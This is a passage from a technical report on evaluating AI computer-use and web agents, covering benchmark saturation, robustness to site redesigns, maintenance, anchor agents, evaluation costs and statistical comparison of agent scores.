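Small score differences near this ceiling mean little. R&D World (2026) lists Anthropic's Mythos 5 at 85.0% on OSWorld-Verified and its predecessor, Mythos Preview, at 85.4%, a difference of one or two tasks out of 361.

XLANG Lab responded to saturation by releasing a harder benchmark, *OSWorld 2.0*, in June 2026. Its 108 tasks take a skilled person a median of 1.6 hours, compared with about two minutes for the original tasks. It uses 31 services hosted by the evaluator, such as an email inbox and a bank, instead of live websites, so redesigns and bot checks cannot interfere. A strict score counts only tasks in which the agent passes every checkpoint, and a partial score gives credit for passing some checkpoints. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.5% on OSWorld-Verified but completed only 20.6% of the new tasks,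 with a partial score of 54.8%.

OSWorld 2.0 also ranks some models differently. Claude Fable 5 leads Claude Opus 5 on OSWorld-Verified by 86.0% to 83.4%, or about nine tasks. On OSWorld 2.0, Steel.dev lists partial scores of 66.1% for Fable 5 and 70.6% for Opus 5. This doesn't prove that the older ranking was wrong, because Opus 5 may be better suited to long tasks. But a narrow lead on OSWorld-Verified is a poor basis for choosing an agent for long tasks.

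Scores on OSWorld 2.0 are already rising quickly. Steel.dev lists Claude Fable 5.1, a later model, at 41.7% on the strict score and 77.9% on the partial score, though on modified tasks. The partial score will probably saturate first. As Epoch AI notes, OSWorld 2.0 is a separate benchmark rather than an update, so its scores can't extend the earlier OSWorld series.

### Six versions of three websites

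None of these benchmarks shows how much a redesign alone affects an agent, because the tasks, content and checkers often change at the same time. *TIMEWARP* (Ishmam and Marino, 2026) isolates this effect using an encyclopedia, a news site and a shop, each with six interfaces modelled on different periods of web design. The articles, products and 231 goals are the same in every version, so a difference in an agent's score has to come from the interface or from chance.

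Versions 1 and 2 imitate the early web. Some pages have the search box at the bottom, and long articles have no table of contents. Versions 3 and 4 are tidier, with menus at the top. Version 5 looks like a modern commercial site, with icons instead of labelled buttons and, in the shop, pop-up advertisements. Version 6 is plain and minimal. People completed 97.1% of the test goals in every version.

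Ishmam and Marino tested small open models and varied what each one received: the page's code, a plain screenshot, or a screenshot with numbered labels on the elements the agent can use. Each score below is an average over three runs.

| Success rate (%) | v1 | v2 | v3 | v4 | v5 | v6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 VL 8B, page code | 27.8 | 23.3 | 22.6 | 24.6 | 20.4 | 27.2 |
| Qwen-3 VL 8B, labelled screenshots | 2.6 | 4.5 | 7.8 | 21.4 | 14.2 | 21.0 |
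| Gemma-3 12B, page code | 13.3 | 12.6 | 14.6 | 18.4 | 12.9 | 19.7 |
| Gemma-3 12B, labelled screenshots | 7.4 | 9.1 | 10.3 | 14.8 | 9.7 | 14.5 |
| Gemma-3 12B, plain screenshots | 8.7 | 8.1 | 8.4 | 8.7 | 10.7 | 8.1 |

With labelled screenshots, Qwen-3 VL 8B scored eight times as high on version 4 as on version 1. When the same model read the page code, its best and worst scores differed by only 7.4 points. Part of that gap may be noise. Each score covers 309 attempts at 103 goals, so chance alone could put about 6 points between the best and worst scores even if all six versions were equally hard.

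Ishmam and Marino conclude that agents working from images are more vulnerable to redesigns. The Qwen results support this strongly, but the Gemma results are less clear. Gemma's scores varied by about 7 points with both page code and labelled screenshots, though that is a larger proportion of its screenshot scores, which were lower. With plain screenshots, its scores hardly varied. Qwen-3 VL 8B's scores with plain screenshots also varied little, from 0.3% to 1.3%, but only because it failed almost every task.

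They also trained models on successful attempts by a stronger "teacher" agent. The next table shows results for Qwen-3 4B, which read the accessibility tree, a text outline of the page's elements.

| Success rate (%) of Qwen-3 4B | v1 | v2 | v3 | v4 | v5 | v6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without this training | 22.0 | 18.4 | 19.4 | 20.7 | 18.8 | 23.0 |
| Trained on version 1 | 23.0 | 19.1 | 16.5 | 15.2 | 9.7 | 12.9 |
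| Trained on version 5 | 13.6 | 18.8 | 15.5 | 16.8 | 20.1 | 17.8 |
| Trained on versions 1 to 5 | 31.7 | 30.4 | 31.7 | 31.3 | 31.0 | 29.7 |

Training on version 1 raised the score on that version by one point but roughly halved the score on version 5. A developer who tested only on version 1 would have missed the drop. This is a serious problem for frozen benchmarks because teams often train and test an agent on the same copy of a site.

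Training on five versions improved scores on all five and on version 6, which was not used in training. Ishmam and Marino take this as evidence that variety makes agents more robust. Variety may have helped, but the model also trained on about five times as many attempts, and in their own results, scores with this training method rise roughly in line with the number of attempts. A fair comparison would give both models the same number of attempts. The benefit also did not hold for every model. Qwen-3 4B Thinking, a variant that reasons at greater length, scored 29.5% on version 6 without the training and 27.9% after training on the other five versions.

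The largest model tested has 12 billion parameters, so the results don't show how well leading commercial agents would cope. The versions also span much of the web's history, and a benchmark's applications are unlikely to change that much in a year or two. Still, the experiment shows that a score can change a great deal even when the goals, content and checkers stay the same.

### A maintenance routine

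Maintainers can replay stored solutions on a schedule to find many faults before an agent encounters them. For their live benchmark of 542 tasks, Pan and colleagues recorded a working solution to each task, including the type of every action, the text entered and the location of each element. A program repeats these steps on the real site and reports any step or check that no longer works. They repaired 18 tasks (3.3%) this way in three months, a pace of about 13% a year. It is probably a coincidence that this is close to the 12% of Mind2Web tasks that expired in the first year, because many of the repaired tasks may still have been possible and needed only a new path or check.

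When a replay fails, a person should try the task by hand to find out which part is at fault.

| What the person finds | What is broken | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can complete the task | The task | Rewrite or retire it |
| Another route works and the checker accepts it | The reference path | Record the new route |
| The checker rejects a correct result | The checker | Repair it and rescore saved attempts |

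A task can be broken even if its recorded solution replays successfully. For example, if the cheapest hotel in New York has changed, the old clicks may still run but lead to the wrong hotel, and a lenient checker may accept it. Also replaying a deliberately wrong solution would show whether the checker is too lenient.

The way maintainers store a solution affects how long it lasts. Pan and colleagues identify waypoints by web address where they can, because addresses tend to survive a redesign better than the positions of page elements. But addresses can change too, as XLANG Lab found with Apple's product comparison pages. A written plan may last longer. Ishmam and Marino had people correct a plan for each goal using one version of a site. The teacher agent then followed these plans on all six versions and completed 757 of the 768 training tasks. Maintainers could use the same method to record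 a new path after a redesign.

Some tasks need more frequent checks than others. XLANG Lab added a field called "possibility_of_env_change" to OSWorld's task files to mark tasks that depend on outside conditions. Evaluators can replay these tasks just before a test and report the score with and without them. However, the rating is only a judgment. One task record on Hugging Face is rated "low", even though its set-up opens three live websites and its checker expects a Google search URL in a particular format.

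Maintainers should release a new dated version whenever they change the tasks, the environment or the grading, and keep the old one available. OSWorld-Verified instead replaced the original files in place. Many papers still call it just "OSWorld", so readers often can't tell which version a score refers to. XLANG Lab also found that teams had little incentive to report faults, and that some corrected tasks privately or modified them to get higher scores, which means two teams could publish scores for different tests under the same name.

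OSWorld 2.0 has dated releases, which help identify the version tested, but a complete version label also needs to name the grader, because model judgments make up 11.53% of the total score. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026), a paper on agents for long tasks, reports both. It used release osworld-v2-2026.06.24, with that release's task files, virtual machine image and mock websites, and had the model qwen3.7-plus grade the results and play the user. Other teams have used Claude Opus 4.8 for grading.

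Maintainers also need a rule for retiring tasks. Xue and colleagues promise to replace any outdated task in Online-Mind2Web with one of similar difficulty, measured by the number of steps a person needs. This is a reasonable start, but two tasks that each take a person eight steps can differ greatly in difficulty for an agent. Suppose the maintainers replace 20 of the 300 tasks, and an agent that passed 30% of the old ones passes 60% of the new ones. Its total score rises by 2 points without any change to the agent. Running a few existing agents on the replacements before adding them would reveal such a difference in difficulty.

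### Anchor agents

An anchor agent is a fixed agent that evaluators run again whenever the benchmark changes. Since the agent is the same, a change in its score beyond chance must come from the benchmark or the way they ran it. Let *S*(*a*, *v*) be the score of agent *a* on version *v* of the benchmark. If an old agent took the test on version 1 and a new agent on version 2, the apparent gain splits into two parts:

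*S*(new, 2) − *S*(old, 1) = [*S*(new, 2) − *S*(old, 2)] + [*S*(old, 2) − *S*(old, 1)]

Comparing the two agents on the same version gives the difference between them, and comparing one agent's scores on both versions gives the effect of the new version. Separating these effects requires a run of the old agent on version 2.

OSWorld 2.0 already offers some unplanned examples. Steel.dev warns that the releases of 24 June and 8 August 2026 differ in tasks and grading, and that Anthropic modified both for its test of Fable 5.1. Tabbit's copy of Anthropic's launch table also shows new scores for two older models. OpenAI published a new score for GPT-5.6 Sol alongside GPT-6 Astra's. All the figures below are partial scores in per cent.

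| New agent | Old agent | Old agent, earlier score | Old agent, later score | New agent | Apparent gain | Gain over the later score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | Opus 5 | 70.6 | 75.4 | 77.9 | 7.3 | 2.5 |
| Fable 5.1 | Fable 5 | 66.1 | 72.9 | 77.9 | 11.8 | 5.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | 62.6 | 65.7 | 72.6 | 10.0 | 6.9 |

The older models gained 3 to 7 points between tests. Fable 5.1 leads Opus 5's original score by 7.3 points, but its lead is only 2.5 points when both scores come from the same table. The older models are an imperfect reference for comparing the two tests, because the companies may also have changed the agent programs or other settings, and the later GPT-5.6 Sol score comes from a subset of tasks that run offline. Still, the gains are large enough that comparing a new score with an old one can mislead.

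A model with openly available weights makes a better anchor, because no company can alter or withdraw it. The evaluator should also fix the agent program, the step budget and the judge, and run the anchor several times on each version to average out random variation. On live sites, where the old version no longer exists, the evaluator has to run the anchor on each test date.

A benchmark usually needs more than one anchor, because a redesign can affect agents differently depending on how they see the page. Between versions 3 and 4 of Ishmam and Marino's websites, Qwen-3 VL 8B gained 13.6 points with labelled screenshots but only 2.0 with page code. An evaluator whose only anchor reads page code would have concluded that the redesign hardly mattered. The anchors should therefore include agents that see the page in different ways. They should exclude agents that pass or fail nearly everything,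 because those agents' scores can stay almost the same when the difficulty changes.

Anchor agents also become outdated. An agent trained on the web of 2024 may do worse each year simply because sites look less like those it learned from, just as the model trained on version 1 did worse on later designs. Its falling score would then exaggerate how much harder the benchmark has become for newer agents. Evaluators can limit this by periodically adding a newer anchor and running it alongside the old one for a few versions before retiring the old one.

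## Working out what each kind of evaluation costs

Rerunning anchor agents, replaying stored solutions and having people grade samples all cost money. A simple model of the total cost over *Y* years is

*C* = *B* + *R* · *N* · (*a* + *g*) + *Y* · *U*

*B* is the cost of building the benchmark and *U* is the cost of a year's upkeep. *R* is the number of runs, where a run is one version of an agent attempting all *N* tasks. Each attempt at a task costs *a* to carry out and *g* to grade. Published costs usually include only *a*, and often only the part of *a* spent on model calls. *B* and *U* can be much larger than these published costs for whoever builds the benchmark.

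### Building and upkeep

Im and colleagues compared the work needed to create two versions of the same phone tasks. They counted 17,458 lines of checking code for AndroidWorld's 116 tasks, about 150 per task, and the programmers had to know how each app works internally. The matching log needed only nine or ten recorded screens per task, which people without special training can record. Neither count measures hours of work, and coding agents have probably reduced the difference since programmers wrote AndroidWorld in 2024.

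Testing the tasks also takes a lot of work. XLANG Lab spent more than 400 hours on four rounds of checks before releasing OSWorld, a little over an hour for each of its 369 tasks, and hundreds more on maintenance afterwards. If the ten or so people who made the OSWorld-Verified repairs worked full time for their two months, that added some 3,200 hours, eight times the checking before release. Many of the repairs corrected faults that had been there from the start, so it would be a mistake to plan for that much work every year. Still, the amount of repair work suggests that an hour of checking per task is too little.

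A team that adopts an existing benchmark avoids most of this work but still has to set the benchmark up. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, estimate that this could take a person-week for one benchmark. Their project, HAL, uses shared software to run agents on nine benchmarks and record the cost. They report that the software cut set-up to hours.

### What an attempt costs

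HAL's bills for Online-Mind2Web are the most detailed public prices for testing on live websites. The table compares three of them with prices from November 2026 that *WebArena-Pro* (Kerboua, Pesaran Zadeh and colleagues, 2026) reports for a controlled environment of 20 websites. Both benchmarks have 300 tasks.

| Agent program and model | Benchmark | Bill for 300 tasks | Success rate | Per task | Per success |
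|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeeAct, Gemini 2.0 Flash | Online-Mind2Web | $5 | 26.7% | $0.02 | $0.06 |
| SeeAct, GPT-5 | Online-Mind2Web | $171 | 42.3% | $0.57 | $1.35 |
| Browser-Use, Claude Sonnet 4 | Online-Mind2Web | $1,577 | 40.0% | $5.26 | $13.14 |
| Codex, GPT 6.1 Sol | WebArena-Pro | $166 | 62.3% | $0.55 | $0.89 |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 5.5 | WebArena-Pro | $386 | 62.3% | $1.29 | $2.06 |
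| GenericAgent, Claude Opus 4.7 | WebArena-Pro | about $800 | 25.3% | $2.67 | $10.53 |

The HAL figures may be too high. Since 5 October 2026, HAL's leaderboard has carried a notice that its software counted some model responses twice. The costs in the affected rows are exactly double what they should be, but the notice does not list those rows. If the GPT-5 row is one of them, GPT-5 actually cost about $0.29 a task and $0.67 a success. The ninefold gap between GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 could be anywhere from about 5 to 18 times. The figures also don't account for the discounts that providers give for repeated input.

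Other HAL bills have had different accounting problems. In *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks*, Srinivasan and Menzies (2026) recalculated the cost of 333 HAL runs from the token counts and one standard price list. The median published bill matched theirs, but one was 11.7 times too high, apparently because input was counted twice. Bills for OpenAI's o3 were five times the recalculated costs because they used prices from before a cut. Online-Mind2Web was not among the seven benchmarks they analysed in detail. Evaluators who publish a bill should include the token counts and the date of the prices so that others can recalculate it.

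The price depends on the agent program as well as the model. GPT-5 cost $171 in SeeAct and $736 in Browser-Use, where it also scored ten points lower. Weak agents can be expensive to test because they keep going until they run out of steps. Claude Opus 4.7 used all 50 steps on 155 of the 224 tasks it failed on WebArena-Pro. The cost per success includes the cost of these failures, but it is not the price of completing any particular task. Gemini 2.0 Flash costs six cents per success partly because it succeeds only on tasks that are easy for it.

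Longer tasks raise the cost much further. In *cua-speedrun*, Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues (2026) measured a cost per task on OSWorld of $0.11 for Gemini 3.8 Flash and $0.71 for GPT-6 Astra, though the two models scored almost the same. On OSWorld 2.0, which has longer tasks, Astra cost $7.39 a task at a high reasoning setting. At that rate, all 108 tasks would cost about $800.

Log-based attempts are cheaper but still cost money, because the agent has to read every screen. Im and colleagues paid $0.065 to $0.11 per task for GPT-5.1, depending on how much it reasoned, on phone tasks averaging eight steps. The recording also fixes the number of steps, so the agent can't increase the cost by taking extra ones.

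### Time, machines and storage

Online tests took Im and colleagues about five times as long as tests on recorded logs, partly because of waiting. Aggarwal and colleagues put the usual delay between an action and the next screenshot at two to three seconds. GPT-6 Astra needed 90 seconds a task at a low reasoning setting. At that rate, running OSWorld's 361 usable tasks one after another would take nine hours.

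Evaluators can shorten the running time by running tasks in parallel. XLANG Lab cut OSWorld's from over ten hours to minutes by using up to 50 cloud machines. The total machine-hours stay roughly the same, so the bill does too. Running tasks in parallel works less well on live sites, because many visits from one address can trigger CAPTCHAs.

Storage is a minor cost by comparison. XLANG Lab halved OSWorld's virtual machine image to 25 GB, so separate copies for 50 machines would take up 1.25 TB. WebArena-Pro's 20 websites take up about 45 GB compressed, including 30 GB for a single video site.

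Testing on fewer tasks saves time and money. Aggarwal and colleagues chose 50 of 295 OSWorld tasks that rank agents in nearly the same order as the full set, which cut evaluation time by 84.9%. But they needed 52 of 63 tasks to preserve the ranking as closely on OSWorld 2.0, where each attempt costs far more. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) reports that agent benchmarks generally shrink by a factor of only 2 to 3.5, compared with 100 to 200 for tests made of fixed questions. *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?* (2026) adds that a cheaper subset can still cover the wrong groups of tasks.

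Hard tasks also tend to cost more. Among the software repair tasks that Srinivasan and Menzies studied, the hardest cost $4.38 per attempt and the medium ones $2.59. A team that tests only on medium tasks, because they separate agents best, will underestimate what the agent costs to use.

### Grading

State checkers and matching programs cost almost nothing to run once someone has written them. On live sites, grading can cost more than the attempts. Careerflow does the official human grading for Online-Mind2Web, and its page *Assessing the Real State of Web Agents* lists $3,500 for a full set of 300 trajectories and $10 for each later one. The full set works out to $11.67 per trajectory, about 20 times what HAL lists for an attempt by GPT-5.

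A model judge costs far less than human graders. Kerboua and colleagues paid less than $4 to grade 300 tasks, or just over a cent each. Their judge was a small open model, and programs had already settled some of the criteria, so a judge that reads every screenshot of a long live attempt will cost more. Even at five times the price, it would cost less than a hundredth of what people do. The reason to pay people is that the model judge makes errors, and having them grade a sample is usually the sensible compromise.

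### A worked example

Suppose a team pays $60 an hour for labour and wants to test 20 versions of its agent a year for two years, running each version once on the team's own 300 tasks. That makes 40 runs and 12,000 attempts.

| Assumption | Log | Controlled environment | Live sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building, hours per task | 0.5 | 7 | 1 |
| Carrying out an attempt | $0.11 | $0.60 | $1.60 |
| Grading an attempt | Free | Free | $0.05, plus a human sample |
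| Upkeep, hours per year | 37.5 | 300 | 120 |

The hours are guesses, since none of the projects above published a full timesheet. For the log, recording and checking nine or ten screens takes half an hour. The team re-records a quarter of the tasks each year, because nearly half of Mind2Web's tasks had expired or had outdated paths within two years. For each task in the controlled environment, a programmer spends six hours on the set-up and checker, one hour testing them, and then an hour a year on repairs. An attempt costs what Codex cost on WebArena-Pro, plus five cents for the machine.

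A live attempt costs the same, plus a dollar for a person to spend one minute dealing with CAPTCHAs, blocked pages and outages. People grade all 300 attempts from the first run and 30 from each later run, which costs $15,200 at Careerflow's prices. The upkeep cost for live tasks covers replaying solutions and replacing expired tasks.

| Two-year cost | Building | Attempts | Grading | Upkeep | Total |
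|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | $9,000 | $1,320 | $0 | $4,500 | $14,820 |
| Controlled environment | $126,000 | $7,200 | $0 | $36,000 | $169,200 |
| Live, model judge and human sample | $18,000 | $19,200 | $15,800 | $14,400 | $67,400 |
| Live, people grade every attempt | $18,000 | $19,200 | $120,500 | $14,400 | $172,100 |

The log is by far the cheapest, and it stays cheapest under any plausible change to the assumptions as long as the team builds its own tasks. Which of the other two costs less depends mainly on how long it takes to build a controlled task. If that falls from seven hours to about 1.3, the controlled environment costs the same as the live test with a human sample. The price of the model hardly affects the order because it applies to both online methods. An agent as expensive as Claude Opus 4.7 would add about $25,000 to each.

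The number of runs also affects the comparison, but less than one might expect. Each extra run costs $180 in the controlled environment and $795 on live sites, so the controlled environment becomes cheaper overall only after about 206 runs, or roughly five runs of every version instead of one. A team measuring reliability may well need that many. Hugging Face calculates that repeating HAL's full set of tests eight times would have raised its cost from $40,000 to about $320,000.

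The result is very different for a team that adopts a public benchmark instead of building its own. If set-up takes 40 hours and the maintainers do the repairs, the controlled environment costs $9,600 over two years and the live test costs $37,400. Most teams are probably in this position, and it explains why controlled benchmarks seem so much cheaper to their users than to their builders.

### What automated copying would change

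Automated copying reduces the building cost, but human review and testing add far more than the few dollars per site that WebAnything's model calls cost. Suppose the team's 300 tasks use 13 copied sites, about the same number of tasks per site as in WebHarbor. The model calls would cost around $34. Reviewing each site for six hours, the upper end of WebHarbor's practice, would add $4,680, and testing each task and its checker for an hour would add $18,000.

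Building then costs about $22,700 instead of $126,000, and the two-year total falls to $65,900, almost the same as for the live test. Nearly all of the remaining cost is for people to check the copies, the tasks and the checkers. A team could save most of that by relying on the coding agent's own checks, but those proved unreliable in WebAnything, so the scores would be less valid.

Copying could also reduce maintenance, since the team can replace an outdated copy instead of repairing it. The reduction is hard to estimate because a new copy may need new checkers and another round of human review.

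### Costs that no bill shows

Recording real accounts creates a privacy problem for as long as the log is kept. A screenshot of an inbox or a payment app may show other people's names, and the team has to remove them or restrict who can see the data. Live attempts raise the same problem whenever a model provider or an outside grader receives the screenshots. Invented accounts avoid most of this problem, but somebody has to create them, supply phone numbers and keep them in good standing, and some apps allow only one account per person.

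Live tests also use other people's servers. At 30 actions an attempt, the team's 12,000 attempts would make 360,000 actions, or fewer than four a day on each of the 136 sites in Online-Mind2Web. A large shop would never notice that traffic, but a small site might if many laboratories run the same benchmark. The agent's actions matter more than the traffic, because it might hold a hotel room that a guest wanted or send a fake enquiry to a business. Kapoor and colleagues found agents using the wrong credit card to book flights in a simulated airline service. The agents scored no worse than if they had given up, but on a real site the mistake would have cost somebody money.

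The largest hidden cost may come from basing a decision on a wrong score. Suppose a company gives its agent 100,000 tasks a year, and each failure costs $5 of an employee's time. Choosing an agent that succeeds five percentage points less often costs $25,000 a year, or $50,000 over two years, which is about what the company would save by testing on a log instead of live sites. Testing on a log won't always lead the company to choose the wrong agent, so it could still be cheaper overall at this scale, but not for a company with a million tasks a year.

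Precise scores also cost money, and an evaluator can overspend on them. Srinivasan and Menzies compared pairs of neighbouring agents on HAL in which the more expensive agent scored higher. In 27 of the 35 pairs, the difference in score could have been due to chance. On one software benchmark, the leading agent cost $171 to run and a rival cost $34. Even a gap of 14.6 percentage points was inconclusive there because the benchmark had only 48 tasks.

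They also tested a cheaper way to choose, called successive halving, which gives every agent a few tasks, drops the weaker half, and spends the rest of the budget on the survivors. In a replay of old results, it usually found an affordable agent that was indistinguishable from the best one in the data, for $354 instead of the $5,400 that full testing would have cost. The replay assumed that the evaluator knew each attempt's price in advance, and the advantage shrank without that knowledge. For a team with 20 versions a year, most of them probably poor candidates for release, a similar method would still save money on attempts and grading, but not on building the benchmark.

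## Comparing agents and reporting the result

### Matching the test to the claim

Developers usually evaluate an agent to show that a new version is no worse than the last, that one agent is better than another, or that an agent is ready for users. Good evidence for one of these claims can be weak evidence for the others.

| Claim | Suitable test | Common mistake |
|---|---|---|
| The new version is no worse | The same log or controlled environment for both versions | Treating "no significant drop" as "no drop" |
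| Agent A is better than agent B | A controlled environment with the same tasks, budget and checker | Comparing scores from separate reports |
| The agent is ready for users | Live applications, or a trial with users | Relying on the average success rate |

A recorded log can be enough to compare two versions of one agent, because the versions usually behave similarly and lose about the same number of points for valid actions that aren't in the log. This no longer holds if the change between versions alters the agent's route through an app.

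Suppose two versions of an agent attempt the same 300 tasks, and the new version fails 20 that the old one passed and passes 14 that the old one failed. The net loss of six tasks could easily be chance, but the 95% interval for the change in pass rate runs from a loss of 5.8 percentage points to a gain of 1.8. Srinivasan and Menzies call such a pair "unresolved", which does not mean equal. A team that can accept a loss of two points should set that limit in advance and release the new version only if the interval excludes any larger loss.

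Huang (2026) argues in *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* that each leaderboard row describes a whole configuration, made up of the model and its prompts, tools, stopping rule, budget and judge. A claim about the models alone would require testing each model in several agent programs.

Whether an agent is ready to deploy depends on how it will be used. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, point out that an agent with a 90% success rate and unpredictable failures may be a useful assistant but unacceptable when nobody checks its work. They suggest that organisations require minimum levels of consistency and safety before an agent leaves a sandboxed pilot. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends setting such minimums before the evaluation runs, which stops a team from choosing a threshold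 that its agent happens to meet.

Testing alone can't rule out rare but serious errors. If an agent makes no unwanted purchases in 300 attempts, the true rate could still be as high as 1% (roughly three divided by the number of attempts). At 100,000 tasks a year, that would be 1,000 unwanted purchases. Requiring a person to approve each payment is a more practical safeguard than a much longer test.

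### Screening, deciding and confirming

A team with many versions to test can screen them all on a recorded log, compare those that pass in a controlled environment, and then try the best one on a sample of live tasks.

The team is most likely to discard a good agent at the first stage, because scoring against a log gives no credit for unrecorded routes or for mistakes the agent later corrects. A team that kept only versions with higher step scores would have dropped the module that helped Yu and colleagues' agent complete eight more tasks on AndroidWorld.

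The team should use the log to remove only versions that score far below the others or have a recognisable fault, such as badly formed actions. The correlations between log and online scores are too uncertain to separate versions with similar scores. The team can also test a few randomly chosen discarded versions in the controlled environment to estimate how often the screening was wrong.

The final live sample can be small, but it will then detect only large differences. With 50 tasks and a 70% success rate, the margin of error is about 13 points. That is enough to detect a drop to 40% but not to choose between two similar agents. Evaluators should read the failed attempts before rejecting an agent, since a CAPTCHA or an expired task may have caused the failures.

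### The margin of error

For a success rate *p* on *n* tasks, each attempted once, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error and 95% interval as

SE = √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

95% interval = *p* ± 1.96 × SE

| Benchmark | Tasks | Margin at 70% success |
|---|---|---|
| AndroidWorld | 116 | ± 8.3 points |
| Online-Mind2Web | 300 | ± 5.2 points |
| OSWorld-Verified | 361 | ± 4.7 points |

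The formula treats the tasks as a random sample from a population of similar tasks. Benchmark builders do not choose tasks that way, so the interval accounts for chance but not for bias in how the tasks were chosen. The formula also assumes the tasks are independent. WebArena's 812 tasks come from only 241 templates, and an agent that can do one task from a template can often do the others. If tasks from the same template always passed or failed together, the margin would be about 5.8 points instead of 3.2. Miller recommends "clustered" standard errors for such groups, and found them up to three times as large as the simple ones on language tests.

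### Wins and losses on the same tasks

Suppose agent A passes 210 of 300 tasks and agent B passes 195. Their separate intervals overlap, and treating the two results as unrelated samples puts A's lead anywhere from −2.5 to 12.5 points. But both agents attempted the same tasks, so much of that uncertainty comes from tasks that are easy or hard for both. A paired test removes it by looking only at the tasks on which the agents differ. The same totals can arise in different ways:

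| | Agents mostly agree | Agents often disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Both pass | 180 | 150 |
| Only A passes | 30 | 60 |
| Only B passes | 15 | 45 |
| Both fail | 75 | 45 |
| 95% interval for A's lead | 0.7 to 9.3 points | −1.7 to 11.7 points |
| Exact *p*-value | 0.04 | 0.17 |

The usual test is McNemar's. With *b* tasks that only A passes and *c* that only B passes, its statistic is

χ² = (*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*)

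The statistic is significant at the 5% level when it exceeds 3.84. It is 5.0 when the agents mostly agree and 2.1 when they often disagree. The *p*-values in the table come from the exact version of the test, which is safer for small counts. A reader who has only the two totals cannot tell which case applies, so evaluators should publish the result for every task.

Leaderboards add the problem of many comparisons. Ten agents form 45 pairs, and if all ten were equally good, testing each pair at the 5% level would still produce about two false differences on average. Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, corrected for this on OSWorld-Verified. Of the top ten agents, the seven with published results for each task fell into two tiers, and no agent was distinguishable from the one ranked next to it. Dong and colleagues recommend reporting tiers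 instead of ranks.

*Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) reports a similar result for SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repair tasks. None of the 29 pairs of adjacent agents in the top thirty differed significantly, even before correction for multiple comparisons. Agents further apart in such a ranking may still differ.

A statistically significant lead can also be too small to matter. Huang therefore requires a lead of at least two points as well as an interval that excludes zero. Two points is a default, and a company that would find it expensive to change agents could reasonably require more.

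### Running the same tasks again

Running 116 tasks five times produces 580 results but does not create 580 tasks. If the benchmark happens to contain too many calendar tasks, it still does after the fifth run. Miller works out the effect for a benchmark whose tasks range evenly from impossible to certain for the agent, so that it succeeds half the time on average. Applied to 116 tasks, his formulas give these margins:

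| Runs of each task | Wrongly counting every run as a new task | For similar tasks in general | For these 116 tasks only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ± 9.1 points | ± 9.1 points | ± 7.4 points |
| 5 | ± 4.1 points | ± 6.2 points | ± 3.3 points |
| 20 | ± 2.0 points | ± 5.5 points | ± 1.7 points |

More runs keep improving the estimate of accuracy on the benchmark's tasks, which NIST, the US standards institute, calls "benchmark accuracy". But the margin of error for accuracy on similar tasks, which NIST calls "generalized accuracy", never falls below about 5.3 points. A regression test may need only benchmark accuracy, while a claim about what users can expect needs generalized accuracy.

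In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured the variation between runs by testing coding agents on SWE-bench Verified ten times in each of 12 set-ups. The best and worst of the ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the set-up. They calculate that, with typical variation, detecting a two-point improvement takes nine runs of each agent, and detecting a one-point improvement takes 36. Scores vary more on smaller benchmarks. On a benchmark with 116 tasks, the size of AndroidWorld, detecting a two-point improvement would take nearly 40 runs of each agent if other conditions were the same.

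Choosing the highest-scoring of many versions also inflates the reported score. Bjarnason and colleagues found a median standard deviation of 1.5 points in scores. If 20 equally good versions vary by that much, the highest score will be about 2.8 points too high on average. The team should run the winner again, preferably on new tasks, and report the new score.

### Succeeding once or every time

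Repeated runs also show whether an agent is dependable. Evaluators write pass@*k* for the chance that at least one of *k* tries succeeds, and pass^*k* for the chance that all *k* succeed. If an agent passes a task in *c* of *n* runs, the estimates for that task are

pass@*k* = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

pass^*k* = C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs from *n*. The benchmark's score is the average over tasks. For example, an agent that passes a task in four of five runs has a pass@2 of 100% and a pass^2 of 60%.

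An agent can succeed at least once on far more tasks than it completes every time. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) ran the agent program Agent S3 with GPT-5 ten times on OSWorld. It succeeded at least once on about 78% of tasks and every time on about 36%. On about 42% of tasks, it succeeded in some runs and failed in others.

Pass@*k* suits tasks where the user can recognise a bad result and try again without consequences. It is less suitable for booking hotels, where one wrong attempt may cost money. Pass^*k* is a better fit for an agent that works unattended. Reporting only the best of several attempts without saying so is misleading.

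### What else moves a score

Many differences between published scores have nothing to do with the model. On OSWorld-Verified, XLANG Lab found that the score of OpenAI's o3 rose from 9.1% to 23.0% with a larger step budget. A reader who didn't know the budgets might conclude that the model had improved greatly.

| What changed | Measured effect |
|---|---|
| Step budget | o3 on OSWorld-Verified: 9.1% to 23.0% |
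| Agent program | o3 on OSWorld-Verified: at most 23.0% alone, 56.0% in Agent S2.5 |
| Task wording | GPT-5 in Agent S3 on OSWorld: 57.6% to 68.1% after researchers clarified the instructions |
| Number of tries | Counting the best of four tries added 17.7 to 20.4 points on tau2-bench, a customer service test |
| Judge | Experts put Claude 3.7 Sonnet first on AgentRewardBench, but a GPT-4o mini judge put GPT-4o first |

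The second and third rows come from XLANG Lab and Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues, and the last two from Huang.

An agent with a terminal can skip much of the clicking in OSWorld, and a single step may run a script that replaces thirty clicks. Giving two agents with different tools the same number of steps is therefore not always fair. Evaluators should also report time and cost, ideally at several budgets.

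A site may not open in every region. XLANG Lab found, for example, that NBA.com restricted access by location. The date also matters for any live test, which is why anchor agents are useful.

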